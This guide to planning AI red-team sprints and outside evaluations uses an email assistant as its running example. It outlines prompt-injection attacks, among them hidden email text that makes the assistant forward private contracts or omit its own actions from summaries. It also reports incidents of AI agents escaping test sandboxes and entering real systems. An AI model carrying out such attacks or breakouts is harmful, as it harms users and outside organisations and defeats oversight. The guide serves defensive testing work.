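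The company can weaken a test by choosing a version that makes the product look safer than it is. For example, it could ask outsiders to attack the email assistant behind an experimental filter, then quote their results when selling a version without the filter. The testers should report exactly which version they attacked and which safeguards were on. Testing with the safeguards off and then on is often worth the extra time, because it shows which weaknesses are hidden only by a filter that somebody might later remove.

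#### Logs and conversations with staff

Testers can use logs to check whether an attack reached the email assistant. If the company chooses which logs to hand over, it can steer testers away from a problem, perhaps without meaning to. Testers should be able to request records and should report any refusal. Transluce will publish what it asked for and which requests OpenAI declined.

Staff can explain things that aren't in the logs. But if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage employees from reporting problems their managers would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, according to Boise State Public Radio.

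Under further terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

#### Time

A short visit makes testers depend on whatever the company shows them first. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and returned twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days, compared with about 24 person-months for Apollo's pilot. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they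 considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Two weeks of outside testing may be enough for a small product. The contract should still allow for a return visit, because testers often learn what to ask for only after they have started.

#### Pay and selection

A tester who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good work, but the conflict makes a favourable report less convincing.

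Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Unpaid testers may still have an incentive to protect their access. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access can give testers an advantage in their own research or business.

Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval to take part. A company can reasonably check outside testers for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it could use the same power to exclude its harshest critics, so it should give written reasons for rejecting anyone. For an ordinary exercise, the company should at least pay the testing firm a fixed fee, whatever the result, and have somebody other than the product's manager choose the firm.

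#### Legal protection

Testers need written permission, since attacking a system without it can be a crime. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* treats good-faith research as authorised under the main US computer-crime law and waives terms of service that conflict with that research. In return, testers must stay within scope, use their own accounts, and stop if they reach anyone else's data.

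A company can grant permission only for systems it controls. If the email assistant runs on another developer's model and connects to a third company's mail servers, testers may need permission from all three companies. Vague protection makes testers less independent because cautious testers will avoid parts of the product where they might get into trouble, and those parts may most need testing.

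#### Confidentiality and publication

Under the same OpenAI policy, testers must keep a flaw secret until OpenAI authorises disclosure, which it aims to do within 90 days. The delay gives engineers time to repair the flaw before criminals learn about it. In September 2026, OpenAI included time to fix findings before publication in its principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The contract should set a date after which the tester can publish even if the repair is late.

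Letting a company block publication does much more damage than letting it delay publication. Suppose a company commissions ten outside tests and five find serious problems. If it approves all five favourable reports and only one critical one, five of the six published reports will be favourable. Readers would get a false impression even if every tester was honest.

Redactions can cause a milder version of the same problem. Apollo's terms rule out redactions whose only purpose is to hide an unfavourable finding. METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its conditions and limits as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. A company gives up little by granting that right, and a small firm testing an email assistant could ask for it too.

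### How much assurance can confidential tests give?

Critics argue that paid or closely controlled testers can't provide real oversight. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, says a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of its content. According to Zvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired believe the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have their own dispute with OpenAI, but anyone can check their objection against the published terms.

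Developers also have serious reasons for secrecy. A report that includes a new jailbreak could help criminals use it, and details of a company's training methods could help competitors. Before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Some information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, so neither side can remove everything confidential without losing some of that evidence.

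Most reports can still disclose the important facts. For the stolen contract, testers could report that a stranger's email made the assistant forward a private file, how severe the failure was, and whether the repair worked, but leave out the email's wording. An evaluator can also protect a company's secrets without giving up its right to publish. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which determine who inside METR can see each piece of information.

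Outside testers sometimes need to keep their prompts secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to pass. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes researchers at Google DeepMind describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A small company can apply the same idea by letting an outside firm keep some of its attacks private until the test is over.

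A confidential test can be very useful to the company that commissions it, since the company sees all the findings. It gives customers much weaker assurance, especially if the company can suppress the report. Even complete independence wouldn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested.

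### Laws that require an audit

Embedded evaluation is voluntary in the United States, as is the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* reports that Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices.

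The audit duty starts in 2028. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses independent evaluators. An outside auditor then checks whether the company complies. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says state officials will receive the full report and the public will receive a redacted summary.

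The bill wouldn't cover the small company with an email assistant. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that the director of a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies called audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. That objection is weaker because firms below the revenue threshold don't need an audit.

TechNet, a technology industry group, raised the stronger objection that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards or certification. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information. The amendments don't fully remove the difficulty, because each developer writes its own framework. An auditor will find it harder to fail a company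 that promises "appropriate testing" than one that promises 500 hours of testing by people outside the product team.

#### What an audit adds to red teaming

Unlike a red team, an auditor compares what a company did with what it was supposed to do, and has to reach a conclusion even if nobody finds a new attack.

| | Red-team exercise | Audit under the Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How can this system fail? | Did the company comply with its safety duties? |
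| Standard | Goals that the owner and testers agree | The law and the company's published framework |
| Who does it | Anyone with permission, including staff | An independent third party |
| Frequency | Whenever the owner chooses | Every year |
| Result | Findings for the owner to repair | A report for state officials and a public summary |

Suppose the email assistant's maker had promised to test every new permission before release. A red team could show that the assistant forwards a contract to a stranger. An auditor would ask whether the company tested the forwarding permission, who approved the release, and whether anyone marked the finding as resolved without checking the fix. The company could pass this audit with a vulnerable product if it had kept weak promises, and it could fail even if no one had found a successful attack.

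Auditors can use red-team reports as evidence, but they also need records of decisions and access to the people who made them. MINT Lab describes a framework from AVERI, an auditing research institute, that defines four levels of assurance, which would let readers tell a limited audit from a thorough one. OpenAI's four embedded assessments are not audits of this kind because, as Zvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

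## Planning and running a time-boxed sprint

A red team could test the email assistant for years, because there is always another wording to try. A sprint avoids this by setting the scope, the team and the end date in advance.

### What a deadline gains and costs

The main benefit of a deadline is that results arrive while somebody can still act on them. Patricia Paskov of AVERI told NPR that evaluations can support a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides whether to release a model. That cycle works only if each round ends early enough for engineers to fix the problems it finds.

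A deadline also makes it easier to recruit scarce experts. A lawyer who can recognise a leaked negotiating position may agree to two fixed days but not to an open-ended project.

Equal time limits make rounds easier to compare. Feffer and colleagues describe limits on human testers as a way to keep exercises consistent and fair. Suppose testers find eight distinct failures in the assistant during a 300-hour sprint, then three during another 300-hour sprint after the repairs. The fall is some evidence that the assistant has improved, although the testers also know it better the second time. If the later sprint had lasted only 60 hours, the shorter search might explain the fall.

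The drawback of a sprint is that the team covers less. It will probably miss slow attacks, such as a scammer exchanging friendly emails with a customer for a month before sending a malicious one. It will also miss many rare failures. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, 250 independent attempts have only a 22% chance of revealing it. One automated session on the Crucible website failed 613 times before succeeding, so a limit of 250 attempts would have ended the session before it found the weakness.

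The results also go out of date. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a product may change after the exercise, so the findings describe it at one point in time. This happens with or without a deadline, but a deadline can encourage managers to treat the subject as closed once the sprint ends.

### How long published exercises last

The human exercises in Feffer and colleagues' November 2026 review lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. The review sorts only nine of the 38 by length. Two lasted less than an hour, four between a few hours and a few days, and three for weeks.

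These figures don't all measure the same thing. The thirty-minute limit in the 2022 crowdworker study covered one set of conversations, not the whole study. The month-long agent competition of 2025 falls outside the range.

Automated exercises can be much shorter. Dheekonda and colleagues ran 7,727 trials in three hours. None of this shows which length works best. Ten working days is within the published range, and it's long enough to use both people and automation.

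### The ten steps

Ahmad and colleagues divide a campaign into four steps: choosing testers who suit the goals, choosing the version they will attack, preparing their tools and instructions, and turning the results into evaluations. The procedure below adds a decision at the start, a test of the environment and a handover at the end. It is a recommendation that nobody has tested against an alternative.

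The product's owner decides whether to release it. The other owners are on a five-person team: an exercise lead from outside the product team, a security red teamer, a machine-learning engineer, a product engineer and a safety specialist.

| Step | Owner | Output | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision | Product's owner | A sentence giving the decision and its date, with a list of findings that would change it | The owner and the lead have both signed it |
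| 2. Rank the harms | Safety specialist | A short list, with the worst harm first | The product's owner and the red teamer accept the order |
| 3. Fix the version and access | Machine-learning engineer | A record of the model, settings, safeguards and test accounts | Every tester can reach the same version, and nobody plans to update it |
| 4. Write the rules of engagement | Exercise lead | One or two pages of rules, with a telephone number for emergencies | Every tester and system owner has agreed to them |
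| 5. Test the environment and logging | Product engineer, with the red teamer checking | Results of the containment, logging and stop tests | Every test has passed |
| 6. Attack | Security red teamer | Seed attacks and a log of every attempt | The time is up, or the lead stops the work |
| 7. Reproduce | Machine-learning engineer | Steps that make each failure happen again from a clean start | Someone who didn't find the failure has followed them |
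| 8. Rate | Safety specialist | A severity rating and a reason for each finding | The red teamer has checked how easy the attack is |
| 9. Report | Exercise lead | Findings, limits of the test and an answer to the question in step 1 | The team has corrected any factual errors |
| 10. Hand over | Exercise lead | A named person and a date for each repair | The product team has accepted or disputed every finding in writing |

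The last column matters most between steps 5 and 6. A team that is behind schedule will want to start attacking on the planned day even if the logs don't work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar control on a larger scale, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

#### The decision and the harms

A sprint needs a question narrow enough that one finding could change the answer, such as "When the assistant goes on sale on 1 March, should it be able to forward files without asking the customer?" "Is the assistant safe?" is too broad. The product's owner should write down in advance which findings would delay the release, since this gets harder to do honestly as the launch approaches. Ahmad and colleagues think that people outside the company should specify such thresholds. A small company could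 at least ask a major customer to comment on its list.

The ranking should reflect how bad each harm is, how many people it could affect and whether they could undo it. The setting can matter more than the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model poses much more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. Similarly, a forwarded file would usually matter more to a law firm than to a gardening club.

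The ranking can then determine how the team divides its effort. This is one way to allocate 40 seed attacks:

| Harm | Seeds |
|---|---|
| A stranger obtains private mail | 14 |
| The assistant hides or changes an important message | 10 |
| The assistant sends something to the wrong person by mistake | 6 |
| The assistant writes a fraudulent or abusive message | 5 |
| Anything else the testers discover | 5 |

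The last row gives testers room to follow up ideas that nobody had when the team made the list.

#### The version

Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access. Each suits a different decision.

| Version | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do, while there is time to plan safeguards | It may be awkward to use, need extra engineering and behave unlike the final model |
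| Early model with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals work | It doesn't show how safe the final product will be |
| Unreleased product with all its safeguards | How the model and the filters work together | It may lack measures such as account bans |
| Released product | What a real attacker faces | The results come too late to protect the first customers |

For a release decision, the team should normally attack the unreleased product with all its safeguards, but it can prepare by studying an earlier version. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, to learn how the system worked. According to OpenAI, CAISI then attacked the released version.

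The model version being tested must stay the same throughout the sprint. If the company updates the model on day 6, nobody can tell whether the automated attacks did better than the manual ones or just faced a weaker target. A company that rents its model from another developer should ask for a dated version that won't change. The machine-learning engineer can also send the same ten messages every morning, because a sudden change in the replies would suggest that somebody has changed the target.

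#### The rules of engagement

Lin and colleagues' instructions to professional testers, which Feffer and colleagues reprint, are a good model. The testers could do almost anything in the test environment, including restarting a machine if an attack required it, but they had to tell the organisers if a service didn't come back. They weren't allowed to delete data or knock services offline, but they had to record whether an attacker could. If an action seemed likely to do more harm than good, they had to pause and ask for permission.

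For the email assistant, the rules might read:

- Attack only the test mailboxes on the list.
- Send mail only to addresses on the test server.
- Don't delete data or overload a service. Describe how an attacker could do it.
- Stop and call the lead if you see a real person's information.
- Ask the lead before trying anything that the rules don't cover.
- Log every attempt, including the failures.

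The rules apply to the attack generator as well as to people. The generator may not follow written rules, so the engineer should enforce the first two in the mail server's settings. Outside testers also need the contract terms and legal permission discussed earlier.

### A ten-day sprint on the email assistant

Five people working six productive hours a day for ten days have 300 hours for the sprint. The rest of each workday goes to breaks, email and work that can't be postponed. The figures below are illustrative.

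| Days | Phase | Planned hours | Unassigned hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Preparation | 54 | 6 | Agreed rules and a working test environment |
| 3–5 | Open-ended manual attack | 72 | 18 | 40 seed attacks |
| 6–8 | Automated variation | 75 | 15 | 10,000 attempts, with half the flagged replies read |
| 9 | Checking | 27 | 3 | Reproduced, grouped and rated findings |
| 10 | Reporting | 27 | 3 | A report, and a named person for each repair |
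| Total | | 255 | 45 | |

#### Days 1 and 2: preparation

On the first day, the team completes steps 1 to 3. On the second day, it agrees the rules and tests the environment. It sends a harmless email through the whole system and checks that the log shows the email arriving and the assistant reading and replying to it. It then tries to send a message to an outside address that the company controls. This attempt should fail. Finally, the team restores the mailbox and practises stopping everything.

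If one of these tests fails, the team should use its unassigned hours to fix the problem. If those hours aren't enough, the lead should shorten the attack phase instead of skipping the test.

#### Days 3 to 5: manual attack

The team has 72 planned hours to produce 40 seeds, or about 1.8 hours per seed, including the time it spends on ideas that fail. Near misses can also serve as seeds.

The testers explore freely on day 3. The lead then compares their notes with the ranked harms and assigns areas nobody has tried. The product engineer spends most of this phase answering questions and restoring mailboxes. The machine-learning engineer prepares the generator while the others look for seeds.

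Each seed needs a short note on what the attack is meant to achieve, why it might work and what evidence a success would leave in the mailbox. Without the note, the generator may change the part that made the attack work, and the judge may check for the wrong evidence.

#### Days 6 to 8: automated variation

The generator makes 250 attempts from each of the 40 seeds, for a total of 10,000. If each attempt from a seed has an independent 1% chance of success, 250 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success.

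The machine-learning engineer should start with ten attempts per seed and read the flagged replies. With the error rates in the earlier example, these 400 attempts would produce about 24 flags, which would take less than an hour to read. If the judge is flagging the wrong things, the engineer can find out after 400 attempts instead of 10,000.

The team should also check that the full run will fit in the sprint. At the speed of Dheekonda and colleagues' test on a bare model, 10,000 attempts would take about four hours. Testing a complete email assistant is slower. If delivering each message and restoring the mailbox takes one minute, the run would take about 167 hours with a single mailbox. Seven mailboxes working in parallel would finish in three eight-hour days. Three could finish in about 56 hours if they ran overnight, but someone would have to be available to respond to alarms.

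While the generator runs, the testers follow up near misses and try to combine weaknesses. They also begin reading the flagged replies.

#### Day 9: checking

As in the earlier example, the judge flags 590 of the 10,000 replies. Reading them at two minutes each takes nearly 20 hours, or about four hours per person. The team has 30 hours in total on day 9. If it left all the reading until then, including nearly seven hours for a sample of 200 unflagged replies, it would have less than four hours to reproduce the findings. The team therefore reads half the flagged replies by the end of day 8. On day 9, it spends about 10 hours on the remaining flagged replies, 7 on the unflagged sample and 10 on reproducing, grouping and rating the findings.

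Doubling the number of attempts to 20,000 would add little to the computing cost but almost 20 hours of reading, so the team should decide how much time it can spend reading before it sets the number of attempts.

#### Day 10: reporting

The lead writes the report while the others check its facts and explain the findings to the product team. On the first page, the lead should answer the question from step 1 and list the harms the team didn't get to test, since the product's owner may otherwise assume the assistant passed those tests. In the afternoon, the product team accepts or disputes each finding and assigns someone to fix it.

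### Two days or six weeks

A two-day sprint gives the same team 60 person-hours. This is practical only if a tested environment already exists, because building one could take the whole two days. The team would choose the two worst harms and spend the first morning preparing. It would attack by hand that afternoon and the next morning, while the generator varied ten promising seeds in the background. It would spend the second afternoon checking and reporting.

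Six weeks gives the team 900 hours. Repairing the product and attacking it again is a better use of the extra time than making every phase three times as long. The team can attack for the first three weeks, repair the product in the fourth, attack the repaired version in the fifth and report in the sixth. Slow attacks can run in the background from the first week, so the friendly scammer has time to become a familiar contact. The team will have to record both versions of the product and keep their results separate.

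| | Two days | Ten days | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 60 | 300 | 900 |
| Automated attempts | 10 seeds × 100 = 1,000 | 40 seeds × 250 = 10,000 | 50 seeds × 1,000 = 50,000 |
| Chance of seeing an attack that works 1 time in 100 | 63% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance of seeing an attack that works 1 time in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| Flagged replies | 59 | 590 | 2,950 |
| Time to read them | 2 hours | 20 hours | 98 hours |

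The chances apply to variations of a single seed and assume independent attempts, so they are probably too optimistic. The six-week chance also assumes that the team makes all 1,000 attempts on the same version. The flag figures assume the same attack success rate as the earlier example.

A two-day sprint can show that a serious failure exists, which may be enough to delay a release. If the testers find nothing, the company learns very little. Six weeks of testing supports a stronger conclusion, but the assistant may change so much in that time that the early results no longer apply.

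### When to change direction

The lead should set rules for changing the plan before the sprint begins, because a tester who has spent all day on an idea is in a poor position to judge whether to drop it. The limits suggested here are judgement calls, and a team should adjust them to its product.

#### Leaving a dead end

Lin and colleagues told their testers to move on if they couldn't find a severe weakness. A more precise rule is to leave an idea after 90 minutes without new information, such as a different refusal, an unexpected log entry or a partial success. The tester then writes down what happened and adds the idea to a shared list.

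The list matters because an idea that seems useless may still lead to a working attack. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent but at first thought that the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. Someone with a different specialty should therefore look at each idea before the team abandons it. A security tester may see a use for something that a machine-learning engineer considers harmless.

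The generator needs a similar rule. Most of Nasr and colleagues' automated searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The team could review each seed after 150 attempts and drop it if the judge's best score hasn't risen in the last 100. Dropping ten seeds at that point would free 1,000 attempts, enough for four new seeds. The rule would sometimes end a search too early, as it would have on Crucible.

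#### Responding to a severe finding

If the test may have affected a real person or an outside system, everyone should stop testing at once. A severe failure that stays inside the test environment usually doesn't require stopping. For example, if a tester finds on day 4 that a stranger's email can make the assistant forward a contract, the tester should save the evidence and tell the lead within an hour. If customers already use a version with the same weakness, the lead should tell the product's owner that day rather than wait for the report.

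If the product engineer wants to repair a fault immediately, they should work on a separate copy so that the target doesn't change halfway through the sprint. The red teamer can spend some unassigned hours trying to get around the repair.

If a finding leads the product's owner to postpone the release on day 4, the lead has to decide whether the remaining six days are still worth using. They probably are if the other harms have different causes. But if the company decides that the assistant should only draft replies and never send them, much of the remaining work would test a product that no longer exists, and it would be better to stop and save the hours for the new version.

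#### Keeping time free

The example leaves 45 of the 300 hours (15%) unassigned. No study shows the best proportion, but with no free time the team could not follow up its most interesting discovery. Most of the free hours fall on days 3 to 8, when the team is most likely to discover something. At the end of each day, the lead should decide how to use the next day's free hours. The team could use them to return to an abandoned idea, test a fix or make up time lost to a broken mailbox.

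### Keeping the test contained

A test can harm people who aren't involved in it. With the email assistant, the most likely accident is that a generator writing 10,000 emails invents an address that belongs to a real person, and a successful attack then sends that person a message or a file. More capable models have caused much more serious accidents.

#### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the cases dated back to April and that two of the organisations hadn't known about them. OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says Meta did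 too.

Some of these incidents began with a mistake in the test environment. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test that Irregular, an outside evaluator, ran on an OpenAI model. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, and it attacked a real website as if the site were part of the exercise. Irregular later said its customers' disclosures all traced back to one problem in a single test scenario.

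The break-in at Hugging Face was a different kind of failure. OpenAI ran that test itself, and its agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them. A better checklist might have prevented the Irregular incidents, but this one suggests that even a carefully built environment needs a second safeguard.

These tests involved highly capable models that had been told to attack computer systems. An email assistant is much less likely to break out of its environment, but the attack generator may be a powerful model with instructions to cause harm. The team should sandbox both the assistant and the attack generator.

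#### Isolation

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running software. It now also uses virtual machines, which separate the work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

The email assistant's team can apply the same principle with a private mail server, invented customers and a network that blocks outside connections by default. If another company hosts the model, the assistant's only outside connection should be to that company. Every invented company name and web address should lead somewhere inside the test environment.

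The team must then test the barriers, because a diagram shows only the intended design. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its research environment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommends attacking every service that a model could access during training. A small company can have its security red teamer spend an hour trying to reach outside systems from each test machine, and repeat the test after any change to the network.

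#### Permissions

A model that gets past one barrier can do less damage if it has few permissions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

For the sprint, the engineer should create new accounts that expire on day 10. To make the test realistic, the assistant needs the permissions it will have in the real product, but they should apply only to invented mailboxes. The generator needs permission to send test emails and read the results. It doesn't need access to the company's source code, payment systems or ordinary mail.

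#### Monitoring and records

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising during training or testing. If an alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

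OpenAI tested its new monitoring on a recording of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it designed the monitoring, so a new incident in September was a better test. The system flagged unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

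An hour between a problem and a pause would be too long for the email assistant, because seven mailboxes could send 420 more messages in that time. The test environment should have almost no outside traffic, so the team can use a stricter rule that automatically stops the generator after any attempt to contact an unapproved address. A false alarm would delay testing by only a few minutes.

The team also needs records that the models can't change. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts in a form that nobody can overwrite. SC Media adds that an evaluator should keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, the network rules actually in force, the permitted targets, and the model and its safeguards. If someone discovers a faulty setting three months later, the team can use these records to identify which runs it affected.

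#### Stopping and restarting

Any member of the team should be able to stop the test without asking a manager. The stop control should be outside the models and test programs, since a faulty program may keep running after being told to stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that OpenAI put its control in the shared system that runs its models, so that each research project doesn't have to build its own.

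This system, called Control Room, gives every research job an identifier. The software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing any output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests for the most advanced research models until it recovers.

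A small company can do something similar by sending all the assistant's and generator's requests through one gateway. Both stop if someone turns off the gateway or it crashes. The team should practise and time the shutdown on day 2. If the shutdown is fast, most of the delay will come from people deciding whether to use it, so the rules should say that anyone in doubt should stop the test.

After a test is stopped, the lead preserves the logs, finds out whether it affected anyone outside the company, and notifies anyone affected. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

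The team should restart work in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then checked each type of work individually. For the email assistant, the team would repair the fault, repeat the containment tests and resume with one mailbox before using all seven.

A pause after a containment failure can last longer than the sprint. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. The lead should warn the product's owner before day 1 that a containment failure could delay the release decision. Otherwise, the team may feel pressure to restart before it understands what went wrong.

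## Judging the results and turning them into repeatable tests

At the end of a sprint, the team has a log of attempts and still has to work out which successful attacks share a cause, how serious each problem is, and how to tell whether a fix has worked.

Suppose another sprint on the email assistant produces 200 attempts that both the judge and a human reviewer count as successes, and that all of them exploit the same three weaknesses. The product's engineers can't plan repairs until somebody has identified those weaknesses.

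### From successes to findings

The team starts by repeating an attack from a clean mailbox, because an earlier test message may have helped it succeed the first time. An attack that works three times in ten is still a finding, and the report should give that rate. An attack that fails all ten repeats may also be real, because one that works 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The team should mark it "not reproduced" and keep the record.

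Automated runs need a similar check. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and independently reviewed every apparent success.

The tester then changes one condition of the attack at a time. Suppose the original email contains hidden text, claims to come from the IT department and asks the assistant to forward a contract. The attack still works when the text is visible and when the sender is a stranger, but it fails when the assistant has to ask the customer before sending mail to a new address. The weakness to repair is therefore the missing approval step, which a filter for hidden text would not have fixed.

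To merge duplicates, the engineers can make one repair at a time on a copy of the assistant and replay all 200 attacks several times. Attacks that the same repair stops belong together. The results might look like this:

| Form of attack | Forwards mail without approval | Leaves its own actions out of the summary | Picks the wrong contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email | 74 | 22 | 0 | 96 |
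| Visible text posing as an office routine | 38 | 29 | 0 | 67 |
| Calendar invitation | 19 | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| Ordinary request from the customer | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 131 | 57 | 12 | 200 |

The first two weaknesses both arise because the model follows instructions in the material it receives, so the team lists them under that open class, as Sinha and colleagues recommend.

The totals mostly reflect how many times the team tried each kind of attack. The generator made thousands of variations of the forwarding attack, while a tester made 40 requests by hand to check how the assistant chooses between contacts with the same name. Twelve of those 40 went wrong, a much higher rate than for the generator's variations.

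### Rating severity and likelihood

In Microsoft's published severity scale for AI flaws, the rating often depends on the information at risk. A flaw that lets an attacker copy a model is rated Critical if the model's design or weights are confidential, Important if they are classified as "general", and Low if they are already public.

Microsoft (2023) explained that some flaws count only if an attacker can be sufficiently sure that the extracted information is correct. This criterion would exclude many of the invented addresses in the 2022 crowdworker study.

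Jailbreaks are harder to rate because the harm depends on what the model produces. Anthropic has proposed a severity framework for them and notes that developers and governments have not agreed on one. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* distinguishes a single toxic reply from a "universal jailbreak", a reusable method that can get a model to help a user complete a harmful task requiring many replies. A universal jailbreak deserves a higher rating even if the testers demonstrated it only once.

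The team should rate likelihood separately, because it can change while the severity stays the same, for instance when somebody publishes the attack. The three weaknesses might receive these ratings:

| Weakness | Severity | Likelihood | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards mail without approval | Critical | High | Anyone can email the customer, and nobody can recall a stolen file |
| Leaves its own actions out of the summary | Important | Medium | The attacker has to guess which message matters to the customer |
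| Picks the wrong contact | Important | High | It needs no attacker |

The wrong-contact weakness had the fewest successes but could affect the most people. Suppose 10,000 customers each ask the assistant to send two files a week, and in 2% of those requests the recipient shares a name with another contact. If the assistant picks the wrong contact 30% of the time, as it did in the test, it will send 120 files a week to the wrong person.

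### What a sprint with no findings shows

Suppose the team draws 300 independent attempts from a fixed set of attacks and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, three divided by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

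Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many attempts a team needs if it wants less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

| True success rate | Independent attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

#### Similar attempts

Variations of one seed tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as an approximation, is:

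effective number = attempts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of attempts per seed, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same seed. The ten-day sprint made 250 attempts from each of 40 seeds. If *ρ* is 0.1, its 10,000 attempts are equivalent to about 386 independent ones. With no successes, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.8%, compared with 0.03% if every attempt were independent.

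#### Attackers who adapt or try something else

The bound applies only to attacks like those in the set. If all 300 were emails, it gives no limit on the success rate of attacks sent as calendar invitations. It is also weak evidence of how often a scammer would succeed by reading each reply and changing the next message, as Nasr and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks on published defences.

Kaur argues that a whole adaptive campaign should count as one trial, because each attempt depends on the previous ones. If three testers each attack the assistant for a week and fail, the team has three trials, however many messages they sent. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar tester would succeed is then 63%.

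Finding no failures is more informative if the team has first tested whether its search can find known ones. It could give the testers an older version of the assistant with a known weakness, without telling them what it is. If they miss the weakness, their failure to break the new version means little.

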